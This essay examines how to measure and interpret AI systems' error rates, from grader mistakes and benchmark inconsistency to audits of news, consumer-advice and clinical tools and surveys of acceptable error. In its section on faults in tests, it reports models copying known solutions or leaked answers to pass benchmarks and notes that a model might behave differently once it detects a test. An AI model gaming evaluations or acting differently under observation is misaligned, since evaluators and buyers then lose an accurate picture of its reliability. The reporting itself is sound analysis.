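Suppose the assistant misfiles 1% of typed invoices and 11% of handwritten ones. If one invoice in ten is handwritten, the overall error rate is 2%. It would be 6% at a shop where half the invoices are handwritten, and 1% at a shop where none are. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a test predicts reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

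A seller could partly solve the problem by publishing separate error rates for typed and handwritten invoices, so that each shopkeeper could work out her own average. But each rate needs a large enough sample of its own. A test of 500 invoices might include only 50 handwritten ones, and five errors among those would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 21%.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. The confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also allows for the chance that a different selection of questions would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test without good evidence that one is better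 in general. A claim that an assistant files 98% of customers' invoices correctly is a claim about generalized accuracy.

The guidance (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each question is and how consistently systems answer it. NIST tried this on results from 22 language models. A question's estimated difficulty was only weakly related to whether its writer had labelled it hard. A test with what looks to a person like a fair share of difficult invoices may therefore still be easy for the system. No statistical model can make up for a kind of invoice that the test left out.

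Miller advises against reducing a model's randomness just to get steadier test results, because this can change its accuracy. NAAIMES, an AI measurement network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that a model can also score too well if its developer trained it on the test questions. It suggests keeping questions or answers private and matching the test conditions to real use as far as is practical.

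### Grading mistakes and updates

Somebody or something has to decide whether each entry is correct. Testers often give this job to another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the grader misses 10% of real errors and wrongly marks 1% of correct entries as errors. If the assistant's true error rate is 2%, the test will report

(0.02 × 0.90) + (0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 2.8%

About a third of the reported errors are then correct entries that the grader marked wrong. If the assistant's true error rate is 0.1%, the same grader will report about 1.1%, and nearly all of the reported errors will be the grader's own mistakes. Measuring a more accurate assistant therefore requires a more accurate grader.

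If the grader misses half of all errors, an assistant with a true error rate of 2% has a 22% chance of passing the 149-invoice test instead of 5%, which favours the seller. NAAIMES recommends checking automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. But two bookkeepers might put the same printer in different accounts, so the tester needs a rule for such disagreements before counting them as errors.

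Even a well-graded test applies only to the version that the seller tested. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new and possibly worse one. They saw no way to rule this out except to run the changed program for a long time without a failure. A shop with 160 invoices a month could never do that for an assistant that changes monthly, because even a month without errors supports only a claim that the error rate is below about 1.9%.

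The seller can do better by keeping a fixed set of graded invoices and running each new version on them. With about 600 invoices for each version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5%, and a better chance if it compares the two versions invoice by invoice. A fixed set can't reveal changes in what customers send, so the seller also needs to sample live work. NIST's *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (2026) describes a growing need for such monitoring.

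### Returning doubtful invoices

An assistant can make fewer errors by filing fewer invoices. Suppose it returns the 50 invoices it is least sure of, out of 500, including eight of the ten it would have got wrong. It then files 450 with two errors, an error rate of 0.44%. Its coverage, the share of the work it completes, falls from 100% to 90%, and the shopkeeper has to file four invoices a week by hand. A seller who advertises 99.6% accuracy without stating the coverage doesn't tell buyers how much work they will still have to do.

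The improvement depends on whether the assistant tends to be less confident about the invoices it gets wrong. If it returned 50 invoices at random, it would still misfile about nine of the other 450, so the shopkeeper would do more work for the same 2% error rate. Rabanser and colleagues measure both the calibration and the discrimination of confidence scores. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. A well-calibrated assistant is right on 80% of the entries for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is how often a correct answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one. An assistant that reports 98% confidence on every invoice and is right 98% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which invoices to return.

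If the assistant's confidence scores are good, the best cut-off depends on costs. If filing an invoice by hand costs the shop 50p and correcting a misfiled one later costs £10, the assistant should return any invoice on which it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. A shop with higher penalties for errors would want a lower cut-off and would get more invoices back.

### Weighting errors by severity

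In a 2% error rate, a stationery receipt in the wrong account counts the same as a tax payment with an extra zero. Rabanser and colleagues weight an agent's rule violations, such as breaking a ban on deleting data, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. They define risk as the frequency of violations multiplied by their average severity.

The same method works for invoices. If one assistant makes ten errors in 500, of which seven are minor, two moderate and one serious, its weighted error rate is

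(7 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 500 = 0.75%

A rival system that makes only six errors, all serious, has a lower error count but a worse weighted rate, at 1.2%. The weights are a matter of judgement, and these are mild for bookkeeping, where a serious error may cost hundreds of times as much as a minor one. A court or customer might prefer to use each error's estimated cost in money.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Small samples are another reason to look at serious errors separately, because the rate of serious errors matters most and is also the least certain. For example, one serious error in 500 invoices is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 0.005% to 1.1%.

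### Failures too rare to test for

Testing becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the software would fail about once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A single failure would still be weak evidence of the rate.

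Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the common faults appear early and the rare ones remain. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing the average time between failures by a factor of 3.7 took nearly 12 times as much testing. They also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should expect only an even chance of another 1,000. To expect an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have seen a billion already. A good development record adds little. If a seller's methods had produced ten ultra-reliable products out of ten, the same reasoning would give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being ultra-reliable.

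Bookkeeping is much easier to test than flight control. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could in theory demonstrate very high reliability for a system that handles few inputs in use but can process each one quickly in a test. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure would fall from over a million years to 16 days. An assistant that files 40 invoices a week also handles few inputs, so a seller could test it on years of a shop's invoices in an afternoon.

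The harder part is checking the answers. A tester would need about 300,000 summaries with no critical errors to support the "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% that Pieces Technologies advertised for its hospital summaries. At five minutes per summary, a clinician would need 25,000 hours to check them. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the grading then mattered more.

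They also corrected readers who thought they had said that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They had set no such limit, because what a tester can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. They urged engineers to choose designs that make evidence easier to collect. For example, the seller of a bookkeeping assistant could add a few lines of ordinary code that block any payment larger than the invoice total. Inspecting that code would be far easier than running enough invoices to prove that the model almost never overpays.

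## Controlled tests of how reliable current systems are

The best AI models of 2026 can solve very hard problems and still get an easy question wrong on the second or third attempt. Researchers measure this inconsistency by giving a model the same task several times, or several versions of it, and counting how often it succeeds on every attempt. None of the experiments described here used a shop's invoices, but several tested related skills, such as reading images and issuing refunds.

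### Easy questions with little room for error

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

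On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When the team required correct answers across repeated attempts and all the variations in each family of questions, their average fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a missing ability. The gap was much larger for some cheaper models, one of which could solve nearly every family at least once but only 18.6% consistently.

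These figures probably exaggerate how often the models fail at easy questions in general. The team kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The exam leaves out the many questions in ordinary work that no leading model would get wrong.

The exam is better evidence of where errors occur. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A shopkeeper who photographs crumpled receipts therefore has more reason to worry about errors than one whose suppliers email typed invoices, although reading a receipt is a different skill from counting mugs.

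### Repeating a business task

The best-known test of consistency for agents is τ-bench, which uses customer service tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61% of its retail tasks on one try but only 25% in all eight tries, according to *Beyond pass@1*. If every try on every task had an independent 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have completed about 2% of the tasks in all eight tries. The actual figure was higher because some tasks were reliably easy for GPT-4o and others were reliably hard. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also warns that repeated runs are often not independent.

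*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports a much larger test, in which each model attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of its attempts. It completed 44 tasks every time, failed 77 every time, and had mixed results on the other 386, about three-quarters of the total. A business using it would have found it hard to learn which tasks not to give it.

GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 58%, only 12 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, but it was far more consistent. Its estimated chance of completing a task 20 times out of 20 was 46.9%, compared with 11.8% for GPT-5.2. (The estimates are slightly high, since 44 tasks out of 507 is 8.7%.) GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success and second by consistency, so most of its failures must have been on tasks that it failed repeatedly. But even the most consistent model, Claude Opus 5, had only a 47.5% estimated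 chance of completing a task all 20 times.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are also inconsistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. It attributes the inconsistency to randomness during a run, changes in the agent's decisions, and ambiguous instructions. The last cause could matter in a legal dispute, because a seller could blame an error on a vague request. The customer could reply that a product sold to ordinary people has to handle the vague requests they make.

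Consistency also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on three types of multi-stage analytical task. On one type, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they made every decision correctly in all three attempts, and the best agent managed this on only one task in nine. Claude Sonnet 5 was steady on one type and erratic on another, while GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic on the first and steadier on the second. A single consistency score for either model would have hidden these differences between task types.

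### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general ones from the GAIA test, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline ones from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times, with its randomness set to zero where the provider allowed this. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time.

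Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low in every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. A seller that moves its assistant to a larger model may therefore raise its accuracy without making it more consistent.

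Most models performed well when a tool failed or a date changed format. Several were more sensitive to rewording, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the newest models were no better than older ones at giving lower confidence to their wrong answers, and some were worse.

The most common rule violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

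The Princeton study had only 26 airline tasks, so a gap of ten percentage points between two models could easily be chance. The newest OpenAI model it tested was GPT-5.5, so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra, which was much more consistent than GPT-5.2 on the 507 business tasks. Consistency may have improved faster since the study, at least on structured work.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the reliability a system needs depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. For example, a misfiled invoice takes a shopkeeper a few seconds to fix if she checks every entry before it reaches her accounts, but it can cost her money if the assistant also pays the bills automatically.

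### Guessing when the answer is unknown

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures whether models guess when they lack a fact. Its results include a "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for an error rate. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. These add up to more than 100% because they are shares of different totals:

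hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly

The denominator is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. For GPT-5, that was 61% of the questions, and 81% of those is about 49% of all questions. The table shows the same conversion for two other models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Mostly declined | "Hallucination rate" | Correct share of answers given |
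|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, mainly because it answered far fewer questions. When the two models answered, they were right about equally often. Artificial Analysis regards Haiku as the more reliable of the two, which makes sense for a user who would rather have no answer than a false one. The questions are very difficult, and when the test launched in November 2025, only three leading models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

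A good bookkeeping assistant can have a high hallucination rate. If it files 490 of 500 invoices correctly, misfiles ten and returns none to the shopkeeper, its error rate is 2%, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it guessed on every invoice it could not file correctly. If it had returned eight of those ten, its error rate would have been 0.4% and its hallucination rate 20%. The hallucination rate therefore helps to judge whether a system detects its own doubtful cases, but a customer cannot use it to predict how many mistakes she will find.

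### Half the time or four times in five

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, expresses this as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's estimates for the best public models in February and March 2026. The 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, while the 80% horizon was about an hour and a half. Both horizons have grown at a similar pace, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant.

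Even 80% is a low success rate for most products. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length. Such a curve, drawn through the two estimates, reaches 98% only for tasks that take a person about two minutes. This extrapolation is rough because it goes far beyond both estimates, and METR's tasks are mostly technical. But it shows why a seller who advertises that an agent can do a day's work should also state how often it succeeds.

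METR updated its measurements in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving rapidly on work that a computer can check, such as coding, but were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Bookkeeping includes both kinds of work. A computer can check whether an amount matches the invoice, but deciding which account a mixed purchase belongs in takes judgement.

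### The same agents on different work

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports success rates for agents doing real work for OpenAI's own researchers, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

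The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, so an average would not represent either type well. The failures would presumably include tasks on which a researcher had to make one small correction, even if the agent had saved her an afternoon.

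In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's internal figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. For the same models, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was 33 times as long in the forecasts as in OpenAI's data. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from his method, which converts scores on a general capability index into METR's task lengths, and part may come from researchers giving agents impossible tasks. Still, the comparison is good evidence against assuming that a benchmark result will carry over to a workplace.

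The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them led its capability index. That standard is demanding, and software that falls short of it can still be good value at a small fraction of an employee's salary.

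### Faults in the tests

Mistakes in a benchmark can lower a system's score. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding ability, consists of 500 real software problems with automatic checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. One required a function name that was not in the instructions.

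If nobody could fairly solve those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, close to the leading score of 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included details from the release notes for later versions of the software. OpenAI found that models from Google and Anthropic could also reproduce parts of the original problems or solutions. Flawed checks had lowered scores and leaked answers had raised them, and the two effects may not have cancelled out.

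OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken too. Some checks were too strict, and others were so loose that an incomplete solution could pass. Customer service tests have had similar faults. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

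An agent can also find the answer instead of working it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. In an experiment described in a post by the software company Hyrax (2026), the coding company Cursor blocked access to those histories and restricted internet access, and the score of Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looking up a known fix is sensible in real work, but it does not help with a problem that nobody has solved. Similarly, Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate.

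A model that can detect when it is being tested might behave differently during the test. This is a more serious problem for tests of honesty or rule-following than for tests of reading, since detecting a test probably does little to help a model read a smudged date. Testers can reduce the risk by using real documents and the product that customers buy.

### Using these results to judge a product

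Suppose a seller advertises that its bookkeeping assistant runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer on *Humanity's First Exam*. A shopkeeper could infer that the model handles most but not all simple images correctly, and that she should check photographed receipts more carefully than typed invoices. She would also have good reason to distrust a sales demonstration, because a model that files an invoice correctly once may fail when the same supplier sends a nearly identical one next month.

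She could not infer the assistant's error rate. The model was inconsistent on 7.6% of the exam's question families, but those were unusual questions, and the figure combines several attempts. The product also adds its own instructions, tools and checks to the model. Rabanser and colleagues tried only one such set-up for each benchmark and warn that another could give different results. An ordinary program that compares each entry with the invoice total might catch most misread amounts, while a badly written instruction could send every fuel receipt to the wrong account.

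Rankings could help a buyer choose between products if the test resembled her work, but she would need to know what the rankings measured. A shop that checks every entry might prefer the assistant with the highest average accuracy. If the assistant works unsupervised, the shop might do better with a slightly less accurate one that fails predictably, on the same few suppliers every month.

The shopkeeper would learn more from repeated tests of the assistant itself that report results separately for typed and photographed invoices and include the share of invoices it returned. With only a score for the underlying model, she does not know whether to expect one wrong invoice a week or five.

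## Errors observed in use and how much error people accept

Audits of AI products on sale test the whole product, not just the underlying model. Published audits mostly cover news, consumer advice and medicine. The error rates they report depend heavily on who chose the questions, who graded the answers and what the graders counted as an error. Surveys of how much error people will accept also give evidence of what a buyer could reasonably expect.

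### News answers graded by journalists

In mid-2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters asked each assistant the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The organisers chose the questions from real audience searches without regard to difficulty, and preferred topics that most of the broadcasters had covered. Then 271 journalists from those broadcasters graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

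The journalists found significant inaccuracies, meaning ones that could materially mislead a reader, in 20% of the answers. They also graded sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. Across all the criteria, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of the answers, though an answer that cites no source can still be true.

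The graders worked for organisations that lose visitors to AI assistants, which may have made them strict. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. But the organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, so the test included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Results also differed between broadcasters. The German broadcaster DW found significant problems in 53% of the answers it graded and accuracy problems in 29%, though this may reflect worse answers rather than stricter grading.

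Error rates varied widely with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

The figures are also old. The share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026, although companies had replaced most of the models by then. A court would need newer evidence to decide what a customer could expect today.

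### Scores for consumer advice

In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools with 40 common questions about money, law, health and travel. Its own experts graded the answers, and overall scores ranged from 55% to 71% (*ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*). In 2026, Which? asked five free tools 15 personal finance questions, chosen from search trends, and gave them accuracy scores of 58% to 67%.

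The graders in 2026 gave each answer up to 20 marks for accuracy, so a score of 67% does not mean that a third of the answers were wrong. If every answer had got 13 marks because it left out a useful detail, the score would have been 65% without a single false statement. Google fairly objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. Which? still found clear errors, such as a savings account that ChatGPT made up and tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

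One of the 2025 questions asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, deliberately overstating the £20,000 limit for these tax-free accounts. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure. A competent financial adviser would have done so, though a seller might blame the customer for the error.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which can show day-to-day changes that neither Which? test was designed to measure. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes accurate answers to many of the questions, but also outdated figures presented as current and rules for one part of the UK presented as applying everywhere. These errors are hard for a customer to spot because the answer was often correct once or is correct somewhere else.

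### How the grading standard changes the error rate

The effect of the grading standard is clearest in an audit of AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes from recordings of consultations. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products. An AI model listed 13,678 possible errors and set aside the less important ones, leaving 5,898. That model and a second one then tried to refute each of these, and a third decided when they disagreed. At least one error withstood this review in 31.3% of the 565 notes.

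The team then rechecked a fifth of the notes with the same evidence, but instructed the reviewing model to be more lenient about what to accept as an error. The share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of these notes contained an error.

Doctors' checks indicated that the errors in the strict count were real but that the count left some out. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 of the confirmed errors in a blind sample. A doctor on the team reviewed nine rejected candidates and considered all nine to be real errors.

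### Advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya, added an AI adviser to its medical records system. Clinicians could ask it to review their notes during a visit. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024. They found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the AI's responses, and safety concerns in 37% of the notes that clinicians had written before consulting it.

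The clinicians and the AI did different tasks, so these percentages don't show that the AI was five times safer. A clinician had to examine a patient and decide what was wrong, whereas the AI commented on what the clinician had already written. Advice counted as "harmful" if it could cause harm, and follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed.

The clinicians were supposed to catch bad advice, but they fully or partly followed it in 67 of the 115 cases. The AI's good advice reduced a risk in the clinicians' notes in 118 visits. A court that looked only at the 7.8% figure would miss both the advice that clinicians rejected and the mistakes that the AI helped them correct.

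A later study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared clinicians who had a newer version of the tool, which ran automatically, with clinicians who did not have the tool. It covered 39,849 visits in 15 Penda clinics, and independent doctors rated the visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% with it and 55% without. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

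This comparison is useful to a buyer because it measures whether she is better off with the product. A shop could do the same by comparing its books from before and after it started using an assistant, provided somebody checked both sets equally carefully.

Customers' approval is a poor measure of an AI system's reliability. In 102,059 online medical visits described in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time, but they could see the list when they chose. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, warns that a high acceptance rate may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. If a seller announces that customers accept 98% of its assistant's entries, many of those customers may be clicking "accept" without checking.

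### If a competent person is the comparator

Courts have compared products with the alternatives available to the buyer, and for many AI products one alternative is a person. A few studies have measured AI systems and people on the same kind of work.

| Task and error | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays classified wrongly for osteoarthritis | 13% | 10–14% |
| Bleeds missed on brain scans | 4.1% | 1.1% |
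| False alarms on brain scans without a bleed | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| Doctors' notes with invented content | 31% | 20% |

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports the knee figures from an earlier study that compared both the AI and human readers with experts. Compared with competent readers, an AI that gets 13% wrong is within the normal range. Someone judging the AI without having seen the human figures might well think 13% was terrible.

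By contrast, the brain scan figures in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* show that the AI would fail badly as a replacement for a radiologist. But the radiologists could see the AI's results, so their low error rates measure how well they did with AI assistance. A court couldn't tell from these figures how well the same radiologists would have done alone.

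Fox and colleagues cite the figures for doctors' notes from a comparison by an AI scribe vendor. They point out that the rate of invented content, found in a fifth of doctors' own notes, depends on the standard used as well as on the notes. The comparison is still informative because the same standard was applied to both sets of notes. The EBU study graded only the assistants, although the EBU accepts that all news organisations sometimes make the kinds of errors it counted. We therefore can't tell from its 45% figure how much worse the assistants were than a journalist answering the same questions.

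Comparing the system with a person also requires deciding which person. Without the system, a shop might employ an experienced bookkeeper, or the owner might do the books herself late at night. The owner's error rate could easily be above 2%, but a seller that advertises professional bookkeeping invites comparison with a professional.

People and software also differ in what happens after a mistake. Suppose a bookkeeper and an AI assistant both misread the invoice layout of a supplier that bills every week. The bookkeeper makes one error, the owner corrects him, and he gets the other 51 invoices right. An assistant that does not learn from corrections makes 52 errors in the year. Both might have had the same error rate in a test that included one invoice from each supplier.

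### What people say they would accept

Lenskjold and colleagues became interested in acceptable error rates when their hospital in Copenhagen started using AI to classify knee X-rays and it misclassified the first patient's. At a staff meeting in February 2022, they asked attendees what error rate they would accept from human readers of such X-rays, and then from AI. The 44 people included in the results accepted an average error rate of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

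By this standard, the staff would have rejected the AI, which had an error rate of 13%, and some of the human readers. The poll was informal, the 44 respondents included secretaries and administrators, and everyone answered the questions in the same order. The team also excluded one person who would have accepted an 80% error rate for AI, which would have raised the average for AI to about 8.4%. Answers varied so widely that the average hardly represents a shared view.

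Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were also more forgiving of radiologists who missed a cancer than of AI that did. They considered human error understandable but expected technology to work, and two of them worried that an AI could repeat the same mistake across many patients. That worry is a good reason to hold AI to a stricter standard, and a better one than the feeling that machines should be perfect, which would rule out a product that made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

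The preference for human error over AI error seems to weaken when people have to compare complete options. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* describes a conjoint study, in which participants rank combinations of features instead of answering a direct question. Patients cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. They cared much less about whether a human or an AI made the decision, and very little about which of the two checked it.

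People may also want safeguards that do not reduce the error rate. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), people chose between AI hiring systems with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Their preference for having a right to appeal and a way to opt out was about equally strong at all three rates. An easy way to correct entries might therefore help make a bookkeeping assistant acceptable, even if it rarely makes mistakes. But the lowest rate tested was 10%, so the results may not apply to a product that is wrong 2% of the time.

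People expect more accuracy from AI at work than in their personal lives. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries in September 2024. Of the 170 who answered both questions, 67% rated accuracy as very or extremely important in AI tools for work, compared with 33% for personal use. This supports holding a bookkeeping assistant to a higher standard than a chatbot that suggests recipes. It doesn't establish an acceptable error rate, because Besanson and Todeschini didn't define "accurate" in the survey.

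What people do might be better evidence of how much error they accept than what they say, but it is hard to interpret. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes an Ipsos study for a UK publishers' body in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on a media link in an answer. Reeves treats this as a sign that people settle for convenient answers, but some of them may have believed the answer. In the 2025 Which? survey, 47% of people who searched the web with AI trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. People who keep using an assistant because they haven't noticed its mistakes haven't agreed to accept them.

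### Why the kind of error matters

Rane (2024) argues in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the type of mistake an AI makes matters as well as the number of mistakes. She suggests considering whether a person could understand the mistake, work around it and limit the damage.

AI can fail on cases that people find easy. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* describes an AI that misread 14 of 148 X-rays, each of which more than 90% of the radiologists in the study had read correctly. In one, it missed a bone disease that its developers had not trained it to find. Colleagues would check the X-rays they know are difficult, so they could miss this kind of error.

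People seem to judge an AI's errors more harshly when the errors are harder to excuse. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI meant to detect people near railway tracks. For scenes with two to four people, the average rating was 94 when the AI found everyone, 73 when it missed someone for an understandable reason, and 51 when the miss was harder to excuse. Missing even a barely visible person lowered the rating. Participants were more lenient when the AI missed someone very briefly.

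The direction of an error can also matter. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes a test with separate limits for advice that was too cautious and advice that was not cautious enough. The system met the first limit but not the second, because it too often gave less urgent advice to people who needed a clinician. A single error rate would have counted unnecessary appointments and missed illnesses together.

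The same error can also be tolerable at one stage of a job and not at another. *From Process to Evidence* points out that the acceptable rate of invented citations differs between an exploratory research memo, which a lawyer can still check, and a brief filed in court.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found no sign that the type of error affected people's willingness to follow an AI's advice in a simulated medical task. The participants were not medical professionals, and neither type of error had worse consequences in the task, so they may have had no reason to treat a missed illness as worse than a false alarm.

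### Whether a survey can prove what is reasonable

The legal test is objective, so a court cannot simply adopt the average answer to a survey. Rane points out that the reasonable person is not the average person, since many people occasionally text while driving and a reasonable person would not. She is writing mainly about how AI models should behave, but the point also applies to what buyers may expect of a product. A court would not have to require an assistant to be free of mistakes because most shopkeepers said it should be, or accept a 10% error rate because most customers had stopped checking.

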